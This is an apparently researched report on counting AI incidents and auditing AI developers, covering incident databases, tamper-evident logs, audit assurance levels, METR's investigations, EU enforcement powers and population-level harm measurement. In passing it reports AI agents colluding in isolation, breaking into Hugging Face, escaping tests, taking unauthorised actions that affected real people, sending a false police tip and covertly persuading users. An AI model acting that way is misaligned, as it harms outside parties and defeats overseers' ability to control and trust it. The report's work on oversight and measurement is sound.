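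The agency no longer requires companies to file a monthly report when they have had no crashes. If a company files nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it had no crashes or failed to report them. A one-line monthly statement that there were no crashes would take little effort and would commit somebody at the company to a claim that could be proved false. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticizes the amended order more broadly for not meaningfully addressing underreporting.

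### Reports on AI medical devices

Makers of medical devices must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that could cause one if they happened again. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 reports, dating from 2015 to October 2021, on devices that use machine learning. Patients were harmed in 16% of the events, and another 66% involved a hazard that could have caused harm. Problems with the data fed into the device contributed to 82% of events. Mistakes in how people used the devices accounted for 7%, but they were about four times as likely to cause harm as faults in the devices. A manufacturer that looked only for software faults would have missed some of the most harmful events.

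These percentages cover only filed reports, so they don't measure how often the devices fail, and the FDA warns against using the database to calculate rates. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined reports on roughly 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for judging their safety. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports. The others may have been very safe, little used or poorly monitored.

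AI errors are easy to leave out of such a system because they often don't look like malfunctions. If software misses a tumour, it gives the same result as it would for a healthy patient, so nobody files a report at the time. When a doctor finds the cancer a year later, nobody may think to recheck the software's result. To look for these errors, a hospital could have specialists reread the scans of every patient diagnosed with cancer within a year of the software passing their scan as clear. Some of those tumours would have been invisible at the time, so the specialists should read the scans mixed with others, without knowing which patients later fell ill.

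The device database has one advantage over California's AI incident form because device makers must give the date when they learned of an event, which lets researchers measure reporting delays. The California form need not include the date when the developer discovered the incident. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) measured delays in more than four million reports on devices of all kinds. About 71% had arrived within 30 days, about 14% had arrived late, and most of the rest lacked usable dates.

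### A million reports about child abuse material

When online companies learn of child sexual abuse material, American law requires them to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes reports to the police. The law doesn't require companies to search for the material, and it lets them decide most of what a report includes.

NCMEC received about 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found child sexual abuse material in data it gathered for training AI models. The head of NCMEC's tip line called Amazon's reports "inactionable" because they did not include the source of the material. Other companies' AI-related reports generally included details that police could use. Amazon said it had deliberately over-reported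 to avoid missing cases.

The million reports are therefore very weak evidence of how many people were using AI to make abuse images. Most of them described material already in circulation, which a company had collected along with a lot of other data. Amazon reported far more than anyone else, and an overseer ranking companies by number of reports could have concluded either that Amazon had the worst problem or that it was the most diligent.

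OpenAI's figures are also hard to interpret. It sent NCMEC 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, about 80 times as many. Over that year ChatGPT gained many users and more ways to upload images, and OpenAI expanded its capacity to review those images. Some of the rise may be an increase in abuse, but it's impossible to tell how much from the totals alone.

A better measure would be the share of reports that an investigator can use. NCMEC could draw 300 reports at random from each large company and count how many identify an account, a time and a source. If only 30 of Company A's 300 did, about 10,000 of its 100,000 reports would be usable. If 90% of Company B's 20,000 reports were usable, it would have given the police 18,000 usable reports.

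Companies can test their detection without handling illegal images. Much of the detection compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. An auditor could add the fingerprints of harmless test pictures to that list, upload the pictures and see whether they reach the reporting team. This wouldn't test how well a company finds newly generated images, which have no fingerprint on any list.

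### Why news stories make a weak second list

Public incident databases are the easiest independent lists to find for chatbots and AI agents. Dai and colleagues point out that these databases mostly collect news events involving any AI system, so their totals give only a rough count of what made the news. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* adds that the databases lack support from industry and government, and often lack the details needed to learn from an incident. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society groups.

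News coverage favours deaths, famous companies and strange stories, so the severity problem is acute when comparing news reports with an operator's list. A journalist may also write only that a man "asked a chatbot", in which case nobody can match the story to a company, let alone a conversation.

The worse problem is that the news often comes from the operator. The public heard about Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police because Anthropic disclosed it. Suppose an operator publishes 50 incidents, newspapers cover all of them, and reporters find five more. The formula gives 50 × 55 / 50 = 55 incidents, so the operator seems to have disclosed 91% of them. But the newspapers got the first 50 from the operator's list, so an analyst can infer almost nothing from that percentage about the incidents the operator didn't disclose. An analyst should leave out every story that began with the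 company's announcement. Here that would leave five incidents, none of them on the operator's list. That is too few for an estimate, but the analyst could still ask the operator about them.

### What direct reports from users add

Reports collected directly from users can include far more than a news story does, because each concerns a particular product and can come with the conversation itself. Dai and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses AI to write up doctors' appointments. Staff could submit the AI's draft, their corrections and notes on what went wrong. One doctor might consider a wrong dosing time unimportant, but fifty such reports could show that the software often makes mistakes with medicines patients must take on a schedule.

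Reports can also expose a pattern that no single person could see. In another of their examples, a non-profit collects reports from people whose loan applications a bank's algorithm rejected. Each applicant knows only about their own rejection. Together, the reports might show that the bank was rejecting financially healthy Black applicants more often than others, although the non-profit would need the bank's full records to be sure.

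Even informal posts can be useful evidence. Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, where posts about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. An outsider could have spotted the rise almost as it happened, long before OpenAI published estimates of emotional reliance. But without data on overall use, nobody could tell from the posts how common these uses were or whether the new model had caused the rise.

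All of this is passive surveillance, the term Gailmard, Spence and colleagues use in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* for when the organisation collecting reports waits for people to send them. They stress that it works only if people have a reason to take part, and warn that vague or very broad requirements can discourage reporting or produce many poor reports. Like CSET, they would make reporting mandatory only for severe events and voluntary for the rest.

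User reports may be most valuable as test cases. Suppose 500 users share conversations in which a chatbot gave them dangerous medical advice, and doctors confirm that the advice was dangerous. An auditor can then look up each conversation in the operator's records. If the operator had counted only 200 of them as dangerous, it caught 40% of the dangerous advice that users noticed and reported. Because these conversations involve real users, they contain slang and digressions that an auditor's invented conversations lack. The operator probably caught a smaller share of the dangerous advice that seemed too sensible for users to report.

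## Who does the checking, and what they are allowed to see

Anyone with an account can send test cases to a chatbot, but an auditor who wants a random sample of other people's conversations needs the operator's permission or a legal power to demand access. What an outsider can conclude from an audit therefore depends on who did it, which records they saw and whether they were free to publish the result.

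### What it takes to check each claim

Suppose an operator states that its health chatbot gave dangerous advice in 0.25% of conversations last year. To check this, an auditor needs the complete index of conversations, the text of the ones it samples, and permission to run test cases through the operator's detector. It doesn't need the model's weights or interviews with staff.

Checking a statement that no serious incident occurred last year requires different evidence, because a sample is unlikely to contain a rare event. If one of a million test runs included a break-in, a random sample of 10,000 runs would miss it 99% of the time. The auditor has to look where an incident would leave traces, such as logs of outgoing network connections, security alerts and notes of what staff decided about each alert. The auditor should also interview staff without their managers present. For example, an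 auditor who interviewed only the OpenAI leaders handling the July alert wouldn't have heard about the message board that other staff had noticed in May.

To check that a safeguard works, an auditor has to test the model with the safeguard on and off, and confirm that customers use the version that was tested. Explaining why a model misbehaved probably takes the most access. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

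### Records that reveal later changes

An auditor who gets full access in December still has to trust that nobody has edited the logs from March. An append-only log makes such edits detectable. Software adds each new record at the end, and calculates a fingerprint from that record and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprintₙ = H(fingerprintₙ₋₁ + recordₙ)

H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Changing one letter produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code.

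Suppose a log has 1,000 records, and someone alters record 400 to hide a connection to an outside server. Fingerprint 400 changes, and so do the 600 after it, because each fingerprint depends on the one before it. The person could recalculate them all to make the log look consistent again. But if the operator had already sent fingerprint 1,000 to an auditor, the new version wouldn't match the auditor's copy. That one fingerprint makes a change to any of the records detectable, and it doesn't reveal what they contain.

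The operator has to send fingerprints often, because anyone with access could still rewrite records added since the last one. If it sends one every midnight, an employee who discovers a problem at noon has 12 hours to edit that day's log.

These checks cannot detect an event that was never recorded. If an agent makes 1,000 connections and the logging software fails during one, the log will contain 999 records with valid fingerprints. To detect the missing record, the auditor needs a count from a separate system, such as the network equipment that carried the connections.

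A record can also be false from the start, and an append-only log would preserve it anyway. Of the transcripts METR examined after the Hugging Face break-in, 7% were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

### Four kinds of checker

| Checker | Access | Independence | Skill | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Weak if the company chooses and pays it | Good at checking procedures; AI expertise varies | Depends on the contract |
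| Government institute | Unreleased models, if companies agree to share them | Takes no fee, but may need the companies' goodwill | Strong at testing models | Usually publishes its own reports |
| Regulator with legal powers | Can demand documents and access | Strong | May have to bring in experts | Has to protect trade secrets |
| Non-profit or academic evaluator | Anything from public products to internal systems | Better if it takes no fee, but it may still need the company's permission | Strong, but specialists are scarce | Free for work on public products; negotiable for anything internal |

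A checker that runs a model also becomes an operator, and somebody may need to check its logs too. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, reported on unauthorised actions that Claude Mythos 5 took in a test the institute had designed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), these actions occurred in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute was therefore reporting on its own work as well as on Anthropic's model.

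### Four levels of assurance

A company can truthfully call its figures "independently audited" whether the auditor spent three weeks with a chatbot or three years inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. The auditor takes much of what the company says on trust at the lower levels, but assumes at the highest level that the company may be trying to cheat.

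| Level | What the auditor gets | What an outsider can conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months with one system, plus a few internal documents | Standard tests found no sign of a particular danger in that system | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least, with samples of training and testing logs, internal safety documents, past incidents and staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
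| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and the authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several separately chosen teams, tamper-evident logs throughout, and inspections at short notice | The company has kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to evade them | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

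Brundage and colleagues call these costs very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought both might become possible during 2027 with enough investment. (Some of the paper's many co-authors work at METR and other organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the field's growth.)

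In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor would mostly accept the operator's figure of 120 incidents without checking it. In an AAL-2 audit, the auditor could examine the company's incident records and ask staff about them, but would probably miss a few carefully hidden incidents. An outsider who wants assurance against deliberate hiding needs an AAL-3 audit.

Which systems an auditor examines matters as much as how deeply it examines them. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly finds that a company's main product is well controlled but never examines another, riskier system. Nearly all the known incidents of 2026 began in training or testing, so a thorough audit of the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude could have missed them.

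Under one proposal, when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. Otherwise the company could improve its result by keeping the auditor away from its worst records.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, who may fear losing the next contract if they report bad news. The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where some plants have to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial of a different arrangement, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

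Under the ordinary system, auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit. According to Duflo and colleagues, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when the true share was 59%.

The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for the new arrangement and left the rest under the old one. For the chosen plants, they made several changes together:

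- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant no longer had a choice.
- A common fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- A separate team went back to a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat ones.

Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, whose owners probably had the most to fear from an accurate report.

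Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Assigning auditors randomly might have achieved little without repeat measurements. The state regulator also approved the changes and had staff on the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, so plants had an official reason to accept auditors they hadn't chosen.

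### What carries over to AI

A common fund would be easy to copy. If six AI companies each paid in $1.5 million a year, the fund would have $9 million a year. That would pay for an AAL-2 audit of each company, at about $1 million per audit, and leave about $3 million for other teams to repeat parts of the work.

Repeating measurements should be easier in AI than it was in Gujarat, at least for old records. The smoke from a chimney has changed by the time a second team arrives, but a stored transcript stays the same, so a second auditor can reread the same 300 conversations and compare its judgements with the first auditor's. Tests of a live model are harder to repeat because its answers vary.

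Random assignment would be weaker because few organisations have the skills. If only three could audit a frontier developer, each would know it was likely to audit the same company again soon. Audits may also need different specialists for biology, hacking and company records, and a random draw could easily send the wrong ones. An authority could partly solve this by drawing a qualified lead auditor at random and letting it subcontract the specialist work.

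Assessors can depend on a company even if it doesn't pay them. METR doesn't accept compensation for its assessments, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected how it dealt with the companies. It let them withdraw silently, set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

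A common fund wouldn't change any of that. Gujarat's auditors could count on getting into the plant, but an AI evaluator that annoys a company may lose access. The evaluator needs a right of access that the company can't withdraw.

### METR at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR spent six days on site at OpenAI, unpaid, investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and published its findings on 26 August. According to noze, METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face could have seen the attack in its own logs, but not the conversations behind it.

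Anthropic's agreement with METR on its incidents gave more time, an initial eight weeks that both sides could agree to extend, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Anthropic promised broad access, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allowed employees to share confidential information with METR. Access to other periods matters because a reviewer who sees only the known incidents can't look for unknown ones.

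Preparing for the review led Anthropic to find its fourth break-in, so an outside review can improve a company's count even before it starts. METR had apparently published no findings from the review by early December, although eight weeks from the announcement on 9 September was 4 November. Until METR publishes, the public has only Anthropic's account of how complete its search was.

On 15 October Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

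Excluding customer data protects users' privacy, but it prevents METR from rereading a random sample of customers' conversations. METR could still examine whether Anthropic's agents broke out of a test, but it couldn't check a published rate of bad medical advice. To check such a rate, an auditor might work in a locked-down environment on the company's premises and take away only the counts. Brundage and colleagues describe similar "clean rooms", which companies already use when a possible buyer needs to inspect their secrets.

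METR also spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that METR used internal data and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. The analysis drew on unreleased models, so nobody outside the company could have produced it without permission.

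### The auditors due by 31 December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, agreeing to four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors. The accord creates no legal duty. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

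According to CNA, the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December, and each will aim to have its board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027.

The auditors have a fairly narrow task, which is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An auditor could confirm that a monitoring tool runs every night and that staff read its alerts without measuring how many incidents the tool misses. The auditor also wouldn't necessarily check the figures a company gives to the public.

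The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and pay it directly, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. The auditors report to the board committee, and the four points don't mention publication. If the companies want outsiders to rely on these audits, they could at least publish each auditor's name, fee, access and assurance level.

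### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a developer. If those aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model without the developer's invitation. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

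A developer that refuses access or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information faces the same maximum fine as one that fails to report a serious incident. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a developer doesn't answer a voluntary evaluator's questions, the evaluator can only say so in its report, and only if its contract allows it.

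These powers are better suited to checking some claims than others. Testing a model can reveal a dangerous ability, but it can't show whether an agent broke into a website last spring. To find that out, the Commission would have to request the right logs under Article 91, and it may not know which logs exist. The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their containment and monitoring are a first step, but the dispute over whether the Act exempts research testing could limit what information the office gets.

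The Commission's powers over general-purpose models apply to the developer, but when a hospital runs a chatbot built on one of these models, the hospital or its cloud host may hold the conversations. The Commission also has to protect trade secrets, so it may learn a good deal that it can't publish.

### Who decides what the public reads

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The companies feared leaks of trade secrets, but the evaluators found that the same information could be relevant to a model's risks. A later Reuters story, carried by NDTV, adds that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

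The companies have a reasonable argument for some secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can also be hacked. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator with employee-like access to several developers would be an attractive target.

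This argument better supports withholding training methods than incident counts. A rival learns very little from the date a company discovered a break-in or the number of websites its agents entered.

The terms have changed quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto or redact their review. They record that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic is now developing three tiers of access:

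- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier.
- Those in the second see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact parts of the text, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions.
- The third, which METR uses, adds employee-like access with similar publication rights.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but its right to redact can still keep important evidence from readers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of research speed, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted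 that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup could show others how to go faster.

METR addresses this by showing readers where information is missing. Its agreement let it disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. This works less well when describing a redaction would give away the secret, which METR says was sometimes a problem. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff and the timely publication of assessments.

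Evaluators can put disagreements on record too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In March, METR (2026) had accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 but called several of the supporting claims weak. A specific disagreement is more useful to readers than a general statement that an evaluator was satisfied. Brundage and colleagues would also let the company correct factual errors in a draft, keep its objections in the audit record, and send unresolved disputes to arbitration.

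Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone is ready to rely on auditors' private judgement. Financial auditors can check accounts against settled standards, but AI companies don't make standardised claims about losing control of their models, and researchers have no agreed way to test for it. She therefore wants the evidence to be public, so other researchers can debate what it means. Her objection is weaker for a simple count, such as an auditor's finding that 30 of 300 records were wrong, because anyone can understand the method even if the records stay private.

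When evidence is too sensitive to publish, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. An official who had read both versions could confirm that the redactions didn't hide a finding the public should know.

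## Measuring harms that no operator can report

Even an auditor with full access to every AI company's records couldn't learn from them how many young people had failed to find a job because of AI. To measure diffuse harms like this one, researchers have to use published texts, payrolls and surveys instead, an approach called *population-level measurement*. It can show that something in society has changed, and sometimes that AI probably caused the change, but rarely which company's AI was responsible.

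### Estimating how much text AI has written

AI-written text is a good first case because the texts are public and the arithmetic is simple. People can hardly tell whether a chatbot wrote a given paragraph, and detection software is unreliable. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates the AI-written share of a whole collection of texts without classifying individual texts.

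They treat the collection as a mixture of human and AI writing. Some words, such as "meticulous" and "commendable", are much more common in AI text, so the more AI text there is in the mixture, the more often these words appear. If α is the AI share, then:

observed rate = (1 − α) × human rate + α × AI rate

Solving for α gives:

α = (observed rate − human rate) / (AI rate − human rate)

Suppose a marker word appears in 1% of human texts, 6% of AI texts and 2% of the texts under study. Then α = (2 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 1/5, so AI wrote about 20% of the texts under study.

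Liang and colleagues used many adjectives at once instead of a single marker, and applied the method to peer reviews, the reports in which researchers judge each other's papers:

1. They collected reviews written before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which they could assume were human.
2. They gave a language model papers and the conferences' reviewing instructions, and had it write reviews of its own.
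3. They counted how often each adjective appeared in the sentences of each set.
4. They calculated which value of α would make the adjectives in the newer reviews most likely.
5. They tested the method on mixtures whose AI share they already knew. Its error was below 2.4 percentage points.

"Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" estimated that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for four AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release. At ICLR, one of the four, the estimate rose from 1.6% before the release to 10.6% afterward. The paper found no significant rise at the *Nature* family of journals. Using ChatGPT to correct typing errors barely changed the estimate, but text it expanded from a reviewer's bullet points counted as AI text, even though the opinions were the reviewer's own.

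### What biases the estimate

The formula needs a human rate and an AI rate, and either can be wrong. If the AI rate in the example is really 11%, because people use a newer model or different prompts, the same 2% means an AI share of only 10%. Two research groups estimated the AI share of the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 at 18% and 35%, as Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) point out in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. The groups prompted AI models differently to produce their reference texts.

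The human rate can also change. People who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it. If that had raised the human rate from 1% to 1.5%, the true AI share would be (2 − 1.5) / (6 − 1.5), or about 11%. Some writers delete words known as signs of AI, which makes the estimate too low.

A third bias comes from differences in style between groups of writers. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (Wu and Yao, 2026) applied the method to journal abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the correct estimate was essentially zero. With the same reference texts for every country and field, the estimate averaged 4.4%. It was below 1% in mathematics but 17% in economics and management, where people already wrote in a style that looks like AI. It was 9% for the United States and about 1% or less for Russia.

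Giving each country and field its own reference texts made the false estimates much more similar, but they still averaged 4% to 5%. Ranking countries with a single set of references would therefore overestimate AI use in the United States and Britain and underestimate it in Japan and Brazil. A simple precaution is to run the method on texts from before 2022 and publish the result with the new estimate.

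### The latest estimates

Holzwarth and colleagues estimate the minimum share of abstracts edited with AI without guessing how often those abstracts use a particular word. For example, "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, whereas they would have expected 33% from the trend between 2018 and 2022. At most 100% of AI-edited abstracts can contain "these", so the AI-edited share must be at least (50 − 33) / (100 − 33), or about 25%.

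To get closer to the true share of AI-edited papers, Holzwarth and colleagues count papers that contain at least one word from a long list of markers. They assume that every AI-edited paper contains a marker, which should be nearly true with a list that long. This method gives much higher estimates than earlier ones. For 2024, they estimate that 52% of biomedical papers were AI-edited, while *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) compares the published studies and puts the share at about 10% of papers, perhaps slightly more.

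For computer science, *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) used both a mixture estimate and a commercial detector called Pangram. The main results for 2025 are:

| Texts | Estimate | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, all of 2025 | 77% | Papers with signs of AI anywhere in the text |
| Biomedical papers, December 2025 | 89% | The same |
| Biomedical abstracts, December 2025 | 68% | Abstracts with signs of AI |
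| Computer-science review papers | 28% | AI share of the content, by the mixture method |
| Computer-science review papers | 43% | Papers that Pangram flagged |
| Other computer-science papers | 19% | AI share of the content, by the mixture method |
| Other computer-science papers | 23% | Papers that Pangram flagged |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each figure counts. A long paper with one AI-edited paragraph counts fully towards the 89%, but would add very little to an estimate of the share of content. Holzwarth and colleagues also rely on a trend that ended in 2022, which becomes a weaker guide to human writing every year. Still, their figures are close to the result of a survey in which more than 70% of researchers reported using AI to help them write in mid-2025.

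A high share of AI-assisted writing isn't itself a harm. Liang and colleagues decline to judge whether AI-assisted reviewing is good or bad. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 85% of South Korean papers in 2025 and 28% of British ones. Part of that gap is probably due to scientists using AI to help them write in a foreign language.

One harm that researchers can count is references to papers that don't exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) looked for references that matched no known publication. Some of these are ordinary human mistakes, so the researchers counted only the excess over what they expected without AI. They estimated that there were 146,932 invented references from 2025 alone across four collections of papers. The share of papers with at least one had risen by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. No AI company could have produced these figures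 from its own logs, because the logs don't show which references ended up in a paper.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Jobs are harder to study than texts because no marker words distinguish a job lost to AI from one lost to high interest rates. Economists therefore compare occupations that AI should affect a lot with those it should affect less. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen did this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month, and divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could plausibly do.

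Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Older workers provide a second comparison. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers. If American firms had simply lost interest in software, experienced programmers should have suffered too. The researchers also found that the decline came mainly from reduced hiring, and that it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their work. The gap remained when the researchers excluded technology companies and computer occupations.

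These findings fit the idea that AI is replacing beginners, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured AI's effect. The more and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They also found no widespread job losses. Employment at the sampled firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

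In Canada, by contrast, hiring of young people fell less in jobs more exposed to AI. Statistics Canada compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Among workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily take over. Exposure to AI is unlikely to have protected young people, though subtracting one change from the other would suggest that it did.

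Tahsin Mehdi, one of the Canadian researchers, lists tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth among the other factors. Hiring in jobs that involve a lot of coding did fall, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped. The American and Canadian studies don't strictly contradict each other, because one counts people in work and the other counts new hires, and they cover different age groups. But if AI were the main cause of the American gap, there would probably be clearer signs of its effect in Canada.

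Hiring in France follows the American pattern. ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026* reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5% in occupations that depend on physical presence. But departures from permanent contracts also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed.

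Suppose a firm used to hire 30 young people a year and lose 30. A 28.3% fall in hiring would leave it with 21.5 hires a year on average. If departures stayed at 30, its young workforce would shrink by 8.5 a year. If departures fell by 23%, to about 23, it would shrink by fewer than two. The firm may be hiring less because fewer people are leaving. *Generative AI*, the French study's English summary by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, adds that total employment at firms reporting intensive AI use doesn't differ significantly from that at other firms.

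Together, the three studies make it plausible that AI is making it harder for young people to get a first job in some occupations. They don't provide enough evidence to estimate how many jobs have been lost because of AI, or to divide that number among AI companies.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

Persuasion is easier to test, because researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a persuasive chatbot. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers in nearly 19,000 conversations and found the AI systems reliably more persuasive. The AI systems were also almost three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to a children's charity. But the participants had been assigned to conversations in which a person or an AI was trying to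 persuade them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no evidence of comparable effects outside experiments.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They built their own chatbot and randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

- The first group had a version that quietly argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
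- The second had an ordinary version.
- The third had the ordinary version, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

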